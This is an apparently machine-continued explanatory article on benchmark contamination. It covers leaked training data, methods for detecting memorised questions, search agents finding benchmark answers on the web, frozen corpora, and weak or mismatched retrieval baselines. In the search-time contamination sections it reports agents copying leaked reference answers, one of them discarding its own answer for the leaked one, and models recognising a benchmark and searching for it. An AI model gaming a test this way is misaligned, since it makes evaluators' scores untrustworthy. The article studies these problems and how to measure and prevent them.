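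QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the training phase that included it, and GPQA was only one part of QA-base. During that phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 of the 198 questions. Nobody on the team noticed anything odd, because the rise was gradual and other scores also rose, by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and by 18.3 points on HumanEval. The team did not train a version of the model without the leaked questions, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 11.1-point gain came from them.

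If Soofi S were given the continuation test and recited its training data, it would write reworded or German versions of GPQA questions. The strict rule would count none of them, and the Anti-Hack score would leave the GPQA result unchanged.

Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison. They report that the other rankings didn't change. They also released a corrected dataset and now check every source against a list of the files its original authors intended for training, which addresses the cause directly. They added a search of the training data for runs of words that also occur in the evaluation benchmarks, but the leaked text was translated, and such a search would probably miss nearly all translations and many paraphrases.

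Members of the consortium told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only by reading the data. That is a fair point, and it applies to few other models. The consortium also says a separate evaluation on withheld questions confirmed the results. Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium and helped build the model, so this evidence isn't independent.

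### Other ways of detecting leaked questions

Researchers had several ways to look for contamination before the continuation test. All of them rely on behaviour that contamination should cause but that can also have other causes.

**Unusually low loss.** Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

A model that has seen a text many times gives each token a high probability, so its loss on that text is low. Loss is also lower on questions written in more predictable language, so a low loss means little without a comparison. In a 2023 report on the Skywork language model, Wei, Zhao and colleagues compared the loss on a benchmark's test questions with the loss on newly generated questions of the same kind. A clearly lower loss on the test questions suggests exposure, provided that the new questions are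 equally predictable, which is hard to verify. The comparison also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

Golchin and Surdeanu's *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) tested whether a model could finish a benchmark question from its opening words, but the opening often makes much of the rest easy to guess. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by using prompts that contain no part of the questions they are looking for.

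Reddy M and Karmakar used a related test on 513 MMLU questions with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. They hid either one of the wrong options or the longest word in the question, and asked the model to fill it in. The models restored the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases and the hidden word in 47.4%. The test flagged an average of 72.5% of questions as memorised, which is higher than either exact-match rate because it also counted options that shared at least half their words with the original.

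The 72.5% figure is much too high as an estimate of contamination. The baseline for guessing the hidden word was a random choice from the whole vocabulary, but a language model can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Wrong options also tend to resemble the others in the list. Exact matches on hidden options are better evidence, though some of those options are probably short or predictable.

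DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, never restored a word or an option exactly, but had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. It answered only 29.2% of a sample of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a special kind of memorisation. A fault in how their software extracted the model's answers seems more likely, since DeepSeek-R1 writes long reasoning before it answers.

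A model that has memorised a multiple-choice question may recognise its options even without the question. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 open models only the options from six benchmarks. Qwen2-72B, the largest of them, chose the correct MMLU answer 48.8% of the time, almost twice the 25% expected from guessing.

To find the reason, they changed the order of the options, which made almost no difference. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject lowered Qwen2-72B's score to 35.3%, so much of its success depended on the particular set of options. To test whether contamination could have this effect, they trained a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, on the test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. This raised its score without the question from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% in 15 others.

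The experiment shows that contamination can produce high scores even when the model isn't given the question, but not that it produced Qwen2-72B's 48.8%. The rise of nearly nine points in the untouched subjects suggests that a model can also learn what correct options tend to look like. This could also explain why Qwen2-72B still beat guessing after the wrong options had changed.

Cao and colleagues turned the test into a detector. It shuffles the options four times and flags a question if the model picks the right answer at least twice without seeing the question. They tried it on 5,000 questions they had deliberately leaked to a model and 5,000 clean ones. It found 85% of the leaked questions, and 76% of the questions it flagged had been leaked. But all the leaked questions came from one benchmark and all the clean ones from another, so the detector may do worse at the usual task of separating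 leaked from clean questions within the same benchmark.

**Accuracy on new or altered questions.** A model that knows a subject should do about as well on new questions as on old ones of equal difficulty. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this by writing new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K. The comparison depends on the new problems being no harder than the old ones.

Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword about 100 MMLU questions while keeping the answers the same. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the new version also referred to the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. Qwen3-235B dropped from 83.3% to 69.8% on the plain rewordings. GPT-4o improved by 8.9 points on the questions it had reworded, which memorisation can't explain. With so few questions,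 swings of several points are normal. Rewording may also have made some questions harder or easier, and the study had no questions that the models had certainly never seen to measure that effect.

Programming scores may also reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Qin and colleagues ran 89 programming tasks in their original form and again with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the changed versions. The model's familiarity with the originals could explain the drop, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder.

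For a reader comparing published scores, nearly all of these tests have a practical drawback, because somebody has to run the models again.

### Questions newer than the training data

Benchmark makers can also prevent the problem by asking about events after a model's training data ends. AntiLeakBench, which Wu, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this automatically. It draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as a football club, "head coach" and the coach's name.

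The program looks for facts that changed after the date on which a model's training data ends. Suppose the data ends in January and a club appoints a new coach in March. The program finds that the name in the triple has changed, takes a version of the relevant Wikipedia page from after the change, and checks that the page supports the new fact. It then writes a question with the new coach as the answer and gives the model the page to read. Some questions join two or more facts, and some come with extra pages that don't contain the answer. When a newer model comes out, the program can run again with a later date.

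A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that postdates its stated training cutoff, unless its developer gave the wrong date or continued training after it. Once the benchmark is public, its questions could reach the training data of later models, so the benchmark needs rebuilding.

This design measures less than the benchmarks it might replace. The model reads the answer on the page, so the score reflects reading comprehension rather than knowledge. A closed-book test on the same questions would make no sense, since no model could know the new facts. The questions also cover only changing facts recorded in Wikidata, which leaves out most of what GPQA and MMLU test.

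Rebuilding a benchmark with new questions also makes scores harder to compare between papers. If one team tests its system on questions from the spring and another uses questions from the autumn, the two tests may differ in difficulty. The later team therefore has to run the earlier system on the new questions instead of copying its score. If nobody outside the original team can run that system, a fair comparison on the new questions may be impossible.

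## Answers found on the web during the test

Search-time contamination occurs when a model searches the web during a test and finds the benchmark's questions and answers online. It can affect the score even if the model's training data is clean.

### How a search leads to the answer

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions and answers, often on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, so that other researchers can run the test. Other users upload copies. Papers, blogs and exam-preparation sites also reprint individual questions. Search engines index many of these pages.

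An agent turns the test question into search queries, which tend to reuse the question's most distinctive words. Few web pages contain that combination of words, but a copy of the benchmark contains all of them, so it can rank near the top of the results. When the agent opens the page, the text, including the reference answer, becomes part of the model's input, and the model can copy the answer. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so it marks the copied answer correct.

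### Scale AI's test of three search agents

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often agents find test answers on the web in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). In May and June 2025, they ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred fields; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and the full GPQA set, which each agent answered four times.

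The logs listed the address of every page an agent retrieved. A short program counted a question as contaminated if any address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name or abbreviation.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the benchmark, and submitted the one it found. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

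On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. There was no such gain on GPQA. These comparisons are weak evidence because the contaminated questions may have been easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on the previously contaminated questions fell by roughly 15 points. This comparison holds the questions fixed, but the size of the drop is uncertain because each agent had at most 86 such questions per benchmark.

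A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall HLE score by only about half a point. That could still matter when two models have close scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, led its o4-mini by 2.2 points on HLE at the time.

Leaks on other sites may have raised scores further. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Some of the excluded pages probably repeated test questions, but others may just have contained useful information. Scores stayed well above those without search, so leaks after release can't explain most of the benefit of searching.

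### When a leak changes the answer

An address in a log doesn't prove the agent read the answer there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separated three grades of leak. In the mildest, the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark or exam site. In the middle grade, the agent opens a page with the question's wording but no answer, and in the most serious, it opens a page with both. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether a page gave the answer away.

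The agent opened a page containing the leaked answer for 507 of the 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and for between 1% and 8% of the questions in the other five benchmarks. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found the leaked answer and 79% just after. The 19% figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong at any step where it had not yet given an answer.

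The milder leaks didn't reliably help. On MedMCQA the agent scored 86.1% on questions where a suspicious web address appeared and 90.2% on the others. Han and colleagues counted these addresses, which can overstate how many questions the leaks helped with but also misses leaks on sites other than Hugging Face.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on 149 HLE questions. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address appeared. But those questions may differ in difficulty from the rest, and the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149. Marking those three wrong would lower the overall score by two points.

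Frequent leaks can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another of the six benchmarks. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could raise its score only slightly.

### BrowseComp and Anthropic's recheck

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp. OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 with 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. An agent may have to go through tens or hundreds of websites to find one short answer, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). *WebForge* (2026), a paper on browser benchmarks, reports early scores from 0.6% for GPT-4o to 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

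By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting scores above 80%. In March it ran an improved check for what it calls unintended solutions and corrected the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. It made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had a single-agent score and a multi-agent score, for which several copies of the model divided up the work.

| Model and set-up | Answers flagged | Still correct after a rerun | Old score | New score |
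|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | no rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | no rerun | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The new check flagged fewer than 1% of the questions in each set-up. No score fell by more than 0.71 points, which is less than the margin of error of at least 2 points for 1,266 questions at scores like these. The single-agent counts cover only cases that Anthropic's original check had missed.

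Anthropic marked the flagged single-agent answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For the multi-agent scores, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the 22 flagged questions, and the models still answered 13 correctly. The single-agent corrections therefore probably deduct too much. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent setting, so the lower scores at smaller token budgets may still include leaked answers.

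A model may also recognise that a question comes from a benchmark and search for the benchmark itself, as logs published in *Glasseek* (2026) show.

### Block lists, encryption and published logs

A block list stops an agent from retrieving pages on certain sites. For HLE, Anthropic published a list of 27 text patterns and blocked any web address containing one of them, both in search results and when the model opened a page. The list covers all of Hugging Face, several sites where students share study material, and some individual pages, including a discussion thread and a few blog posts.

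A blocklist only covers leaks that someone has already found. Anthropic also had a language model review every HLE transcript, and people checked the cases it flagged. A later version of the review found three more leaked answers, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Blocking whole sites also removes legitimate pages. If developers use different blocklists, their agents search slightly different versions of the web, so their scores are a little harder to compare.

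Encrypting the published answers adds little work, since researchers only have to decrypt them before scoring, but it fails once somebody uploads a readable copy. Restricting access has the same weakness. HLE and GPQA already required users to request access on Hugging Face, and the leaks that Han and colleagues found came from unrestricted copies uploaded by third parties. Han and colleagues also expect more capable agents to get past simple encryption. Keeping the answers private, as HotpotQA does, would be safer but would leave all scoring to the benchmark's owner.

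Readers can check a score for leaks when the search logs are published. Han and colleagues released theirs in full, but warn that public logs can spread the benchmark's contents further. Commercial agents often return only a summary and a list of web addresses, which makes leaks hard to detect. Reading complete logs takes a lot of work, and software misses cases. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) tested an automated detector on 53 hand-labelled logs from a science benchmark. It caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones.

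### A frozen corpus in place of the live web

If every system searches the same saved pages, none of them can find copies of the benchmark uploaded later. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides such a corpus for BrowseComp. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported the answer. Human annotators checked this evidence and searched for more where it fell short. To make the search harder, the team added pages that looked relevant. It found these by splitting each question into about seven simpler queries and running them on Google.

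BrowseComp-Plus contains 100,195 documents and 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Labelling took 14 students more than 400 hours. The team dropped the other third of the questions because it couldn't collect or verify the evidence for them. These may have been harder than average, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable, even for the same agent.

The small corpus also makes the search less realistic. To test the effect of its size, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until it held almost 9.8 million documents. With a strong retriever, the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 from 10.4% to 8.3%. With a simple word-matching retriever, both improved slightly. The experiment included only these two weak agents, so it doesn't show how the larger corpus would affect GPT-5, which reached 70.1% on the small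 one. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) proposes a version with tens of millions of Wikipedia documents, but it leaves out the rest of the web.

Freezing the pages doesn't remove leaks already in them, so the makers still have to screen the corpus. Freezing them also can't stop a model from answering from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp without search tools when it had four attempts per question. The paper's own benchmark has 335 questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old, and every model scored below 2% on them without search. But those questions are now on Hugging Face, where an agent might find them.

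### How far scores move between live and frozen pages

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on both the live web and saved pages, with the same agent software each time. Two answered questions from the web-search part of BFCL, a benchmark of how well models use software tools, and the other two did the research tasks in MultiAgentBench.

| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Saved pages | Change |
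|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | +34.5 |
| BFCL web search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | +7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | +7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | +37.7 |

Every score rose on the saved pages, although removing leaks should lower scores. On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and advertising used up part of the token budget. Evidence was also easier to find in the saved pages, because they came from the benchmarks' official reference sources and the researchers had checked them by hand. Zhu and colleagues warn that the gaps between live and saved scores reflect more than changes in the web.

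The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini's lead over Qwen3 shrank from 46.5 to 19.5 points, while GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 to 35.0. A paper that compared a new system's score on saved pages with a rival's published live-web score could therefore report a large gain that was mostly due to the different pages.

Live-web scores from different dates may be more comparable if the dates are close. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, three agents kept the same ranking when the researchers reran them 30 days later. Over longer periods, tasks can expire. *WebForge* cites a finding that 12% of a sample of live-web tasks did so within a year. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) nevertheless argues that testing how well agents find information requires the live web, and uses tasks whose answers appear on several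 sites and rarely change.

Dated snapshots are a compromise that lets the agent search a large part of the web as it stood before a cutoff date. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses them, and an audit found content that was newer than the cutoff or couldn't be dated in four of 600 search sessions. *OWE-Bench* also reports a test in which a model forecast 150 questions from a betting market whose outcomes were already known. With the snapshots, the model did about as well as the market prices at the cutoff. With an ordinary filter on publication dates, it beat the market, evidently because later information got through. Han and colleagues had to rely on such a filter, so their test may have let through some pages from after each benchmark's release. Snapshots don't restore the search engine's old rankings, and *OWE-Bench* found that the results slightly favoured papers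 and software that became prominent after the cutoff.

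## Weak retrieval baselines and altered passage collections

Two scores can be hard to compare even when both systems nominally search the same frozen text. The team behind a new system may have run a weak version of the baseline, or one team may have altered the text without clearly saying so. Replication studies of retrievers have found both problems.

### Keyword ranking and dense retrieval

The usual baseline for a new retriever is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Each word of the question adds this amount to a passage's score:

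IDF × (k₁ + 1) × tf ÷ (tf + k₁ × L)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. IDF gives rare words more weight, and L adjusts for the length of the passage:

IDF = log((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

L = 1 − b + b × (passage length ÷ average passage length)

N is the number of passages in the corpus, and n is the number that contain the word. The researcher chooses k₁, which limits the credit for repeating a word, and b, which sets the penalty for long passages. With the common settings k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length counts 1.0 times its IDF. Two occurrences count 1.31 times its IDF, and ten count only 1.74 times. In a passage twice the average length, one occurrence counts 0.84 times.

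BM25 needs no training, but unlike dense retrieval, it can't match a question to a passage that uses different words. In dense retrieval, a neural network converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and the retriever returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced DPR, one of the systems that Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel later tested for overlap. DPR uses one network for questions and another for passages. Each produces 768 numbers, and the similarity is the sum of their products, position by position. In one of the paper's examples, dense retrieval can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that calls the character a "villain".

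Training adjusts the networks to reduce this loss for each question:

loss = −log(e^s⁺ ÷ (e^s⁺ + Σ e^s⁻))

where s⁺ is the similarity of the question to a correct passage and each s⁻ its similarity to a wrong one. Questions go through training in batches of 128, and the correct passages for the other 127 questions serve as wrong passages for each one. Karpukhin and colleagues also added, for each question, a passage that BM25 had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer, and used all 128 of these as wrong passages for every question in the batch. This one addition raised DPR's top-20 accuracy on the Natural Questions development set from 73.0% to 78.0%.

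### Replicating DPR

Top-20 accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 retrieved passages contains the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues measured it on five benchmarks, using 21 million 100-word passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their dense retriever, DPR, beat the keyword method BM25 by 12 to 20 points on four of the five, and they concluded that dense retrieval could potentially replace keyword retrieval in open-domain question answering.

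Ma, Sun and colleagues (2022) at the University of Waterloo checked this in *Another Look at DPR*. They first retrained DPR from scratch, and eight of the ten top-20 scores came within 2.2 points of the published ones. They then ran the DPR team's released networks in their own search toolkit, Pyserini, alongside Pyserini's version of BM25.

| Benchmark | DPR, original | DPR, replication | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR's lead, original | DPR's lead, replication |
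|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.4 | 79.5 | 59.1 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.8 | 78.9 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| WebQuestions | 75.0 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 20.0 | 12.6 |
| CuratedTREC | 89.1 | 88.8 | 70.9 | 80.7 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| SQuAD | 51.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 | −17.2 | −19.1 |

BM25's scores rose on every benchmark, by 6.6 points on average, while DPR's moved by at most 0.4 points. On TriviaQA, DPR's lead fell from 11.9 points (78.8 against 66.9) to 2.5 (78.9 against 76.4), almost entirely because BM25's score rose. The remaining lead is statistically significant, but it is a much weaker argument for building a dense index, which took more than 17 hours in the original paper's measurements, half of that on eight graphics processors, compared with about 30 minutes for a keyword index.

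DPR's lead on TriviaQA disappeared once a reader model extracted answers from the passages. In the original paper, the exact-match score was 56.8% with DPR's passages and 52.4% with BM25's. In the replication, it was 57.5% with DPR's and 58.8% with BM25's, even though the reader had trained on wrong passages that DPR retrieved. That 1.3-point gap is about as large as its margin of error, assuming the two errors are independent, so the reversal alone is borderline. With a better rule for choosing the final answer, which adds up an answer's scores across passages, BM25 led 61.1% to 58.9%. On Natural Questions, DPR stayed ahead, 41.2% to 36.3%.

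Karpukhin and colleagues had also ranked passages by a weighted sum of the BM25 and DPR scores. They reported that this helped in some cases but lowered the top-20 accuracy of their main model on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC. Ma and colleagues found that combining the two methods gained 1.3 to 3.7 points over DPR alone on the four benchmarks where DPR beat BM25, and 4.0 points over BM25 alone on SQuAD. All the gains except the one on CuratedTREC were significant. The two methods find quite different passages, with only about two in common between their top-20 lists on Natural Questions.

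Better BM25 results may not be the only reason the combination worked. The original formula was BM25 + 1.1 × DPR, which ranks passages in the same order as DPR + 0.91 × BM25. Ma and colleagues tuned the weight for each benchmark, and in their closest equivalent of this formula they chose BM25 weights between 0.3 and 0.7 for every benchmark except SQuAD. The original formula may therefore have given BM25 too much influence.

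Parameter settings don't explain the difference between the two groups' BM25 scores. Karpukhin and colleagues report that they tuned k₁ and b on development questions and arrived at 0.9 and 0.4, and Ma and colleagues used the same values. Ma and colleagues couldn't trace the cause because Karpukhin's team released the DPR model but not its BM25 code.

BM25 results depend not only on the method's two parameters but also on which common words the software ignores, whether it treats "plays" and "played" as the same word, and which text is indexed. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark for Indian knowledge systems, states which field its BM25 baseline indexes, the two parameters, the toolkit and how the toolkit processes words. It also includes the saved rankings, so others can recompute the scores without running the search again.

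The DPR team does not appear to have published a direct reply to the replication. Three of its members later co-wrote *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021), about a retriever called SPAR. The paper lists the higher BM25 scores and credits the Waterloo group for the combined DPR and BM25 scores, but it doesn't explain why the original figures were lower.

The central claim about DPR held up, since it retrieves better than BM25 on four of the five benchmarks. Some of DPR's lead could come from test questions repeated in its training data, which can't help BM25 because it isn't trained. On Natural Questions, though, DPR's top-20 accuracy is about 75% on the new questions that Liu, Lewis and colleagues identified, well above BM25's 62.9% over all questions.

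DPR's advantage is also narrower than the first results suggested. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) tested it on simple questions about named people, places and works, such as who a person married. DPR confused entities with similar names, and BM25 did significantly better. When Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues ran the same benchmark, BM25 reached a top-20 accuracy of 70.8% and DPR 56.6%. Combining the two retrievers gave 73.3%.

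### Two versions of MS MARCO

In the second case, the baselines were sound but the searchable text differed. MS MARCO is a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million passages and about a million questions that people typed into the search engine Bing. Researchers use it to train and test retrievers, which then go into question-answering systems. Most papers report results on the same 6,980 development questions, with a measure called MRR@10:

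MRR@10 = average over all questions of (1 ÷ rank of the first correct passage)

A question scores zero if no correct passage is in the top ten. If the correct passage comes first for one question, fourth for another and eleventh for a third, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.417, which papers often write as 41.7.

Lassance and Clinchant (2023), in *The tale of two MS MARCO*, found that papers were using two versions of the MS MARCO passages under the same name. In the unofficial version, many passages begin with the title of the web page they came from. Lassance and Clinchant traced this version to the 2020 paper on RocketQA, a dense retriever, which did not explain where the titles came from. The version then spread through Tevatron, a popular toolkit for training dense retrievers, whose tutorials used it. Most researchers who used it probably didn't know it was unofficial.

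Adding titles to passages can make the correct one easier to find. One question asks what a project charter is in project management. The correct passage contains most of those words, but a search engine still has to distinguish it from other passages about project charters. In the titled version, the correct passage begins with "What Is a Project Charter?", which nearly repeats the question. Another question asks for the year of the Maastricht Treaty. In the official text, 101 passages contain both "Maastricht" and "treaty", but only eight have the treaty in their title, including the one labelled correct.

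The titles are also unevenly distributed. Only 64.5% of the passages have one, but 73.4% of the development questions have a correct passage with a title. A titled passage is therefore about one and a half times as likely to be correct as an untitled one:

(73.4 ÷ 64.5) ÷ (26.6 ÷ 35.5) = 1.5

Lassance and Clinchant suspect that repeated text makes the presence of a title a clue to a passage's label. A passage that occurs on several web pages can't be matched to a single title. It is also less likely to be labelled "correct", because the labels come from particular pages and annotators marked few passages per question.

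Adding titles to passages can be legitimate. DPR, for example, puts the article's title in front of every Wikipedia passage. But Microsoft built this collection from passages that Bing had found for the benchmark's own questions, including the test questions. For this reason, the organisers of TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems that adopted the collection, forbade participants from linking passages back to their web pages.

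To measure how the titles affected scores, Lassance and Clinchant trained the same models once on each version of the collection and tested each model on the version it was trained on. One was a dense retriever built like DPR. The other, SPLADE, matches words as BM25 does but learns how much weight to give them. For the TREC tests, assessors had graded many passages per question without looking at titles. These tests are scored with nDCG@10, which is higher when highly graded passages are ranked near the top. The last row is the average score on 13 other retrieval datasets.

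| Test | Dense, official text | Dense, with titles | SPLADE, official text | SPLADE, with titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development questions (MRR@10) | 33.8 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| TREC 2019 (nDCG@10) | 65.8 | 66.0 | 72.3 | 70.6 |
| TREC 2020 (nDCG@10) | 67.1 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Other datasets (nDCG@10) | 39.4 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 45.3 |

Both gains on the development questions are significant, and so is the dense model's loss of 4.0 points on TREC 2020. The dense model's gain of 1.5 points is about as large as the published gain from TAS-B, a well-known dense retriever from 2021 that scored 34.0, compared with 32.6 for an earlier model. A team that trained an ordinary retriever on the titled text and copied its baselines from papers that used the official text could therefore report a similar advance without improving the retrieval method.

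Another experiment with SPLADE helps separate the two explanations. Marking which passages had a title, without showing the title, scored 37.6, no better than the official text's 37.7. Including the full titles scored 38.5. So for this model, the gain came from the words in the titles, and the uneven distribution of titles doesn't seem to have mattered much.

The model trained with titles scored 36.8 when it searched the official text, worse than the model trained without titles. The same model can score 38.5 or 36.8 depending on the version of the passages. Anyone who tests it on a different version from the one used in the paper may conclude that the published result was wrong. Tevatron users had already reported such problems.

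Comparisons between systems that used the same version of the text are unaffected. Lassance and Clinchant didn't rerun published rankings, so it isn't known how many would change. They list ColBERTv2 among the retrievers that used the official text. In a table in *Hypencoder Revisited* (2026), a replication of a newer retriever, ColBERTv2 has an MRR@10 of 39.7, behind RepLLaMA at 41.2 and RetroMAE at 41.6. The baseline scores come from the cited papers unless otherwise noted, and the table doesn't show which version of the text each system used. The gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 points are close to the difference that titles alone made in the dense model, so a reader would have to check the original papers before trusting the order.

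### Baselines in studies from 2025 and 2026

An undocumented detail can also make a baseline look stronger. BRIGHT is a retrieval benchmark with long questions that often require reasoning to match to the right passage. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce its BM25 baseline and at first got a lower score than the published one. They found that the original had applied BM25's adjustments for repeated words and text length to the questions as well as the passages. This matters when a question is a hundred words long and repeats some of them.

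The published variant averaged 14.5 (nDCG@10) over BRIGHT's 12 datasets, standard BM25 averaged 13.7, and BGE, a dense retriever, averaged 13.8. So BM25 either beats BGE or roughly ties with it, depending on which version of BM25 a paper uses. But over 75 retrieval tasks, including BRIGHT's 12, the variant averaged 34.3 and the standard formula 35.1. Once the team had worked out the variant's formula, they reproduced the original average exactly, which was never possible for DPR's baseline.

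The same study found duplicate passages in BRIGHT. In the worst-affected dataset, 38% of the passages were exact copies of others. Sometimes only one copy was labelled correct, so a system that returned another copy got no credit for it. Labelling all the copies alike raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points for retrieval alone. The stronger retrievers gained most, since they find more of the correct passages.

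Recent evidence suggests that weak baselines are still common in question answering over long conversations, where a user may ask an assistant about something mentioned months earlier. Developers have built elaborate memory systems that extract facts from these conversations, update them and link them together. Papers on these systems often report better results than plain retrieval from the raw conversation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, reviewed 14 earlier works and found that several had weakened the plain method. Some cut the conversation into pieces that were too large or retrieved too few of them, and some left out the reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved pieces by relevance.

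Bao and colleagues' simple method, RAW-RAG, cuts the conversation into pieces of 256 tokens, retrieves the 128 closest to the question, and has a reranker choose 15 for the language model to read. It came first among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons over four benchmarks, though its lead on LongMemEval (87.53% against 87.40% for the runner-up) was less than one question out of 500. Bao and colleagues also had a reason to want the simple method to win, and they developed it with as much care as others give to their new systems.

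Their tests on MemoryAgentBench, another of the four benchmarks, show how much the settings matter:

| System | MemoryAgentBench score |
|---|---|
| RAW-RAG, full version | 48.3 |
| RAW-RAG without the reranker | 44.4 |
| Memora, best rival | 43.8 |
| Mem0 | 41.3 |
| EMem | 38.4 |
| RAW-RAG with only one piece of text | 36.6 |

Leaving out the reranker cut the retrieval method's lead over Memora, the best of the rival memory systems, from 4.5 points to 0.6. With only one piece of text to read, the method fell behind three memory systems, and researchers who used this setting as their baseline would conclude that plain retrieval isn't enough. Giving the model 120 pieces instead of 15 hurt even more, lowering the score by 14.6 points. With 5 to 60 pieces, the score stayed within 1.3 points of the full version's, and piece lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens all gave nearly the same score, so a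 baseline with sensible settings doesn't need exhaustive tuning to be fair.

The simple method is not always sufficient either. On MEME, a benchmark about facts that change during a conversation, the memory system MemMachine beat RAW-RAG by 1.5 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers. Giving that model the whole conversation beat RAW-RAG by 20 points.

BM25 can still be hard to beat. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared it with dense retrieval and with methods that organise the text as a graph of linked facts. BM25 outperformed both when each method could retrieve a similar amount of text, even after the questions were reworded to share fewer words with the passages. That control covers only the study's two smallest corpora.

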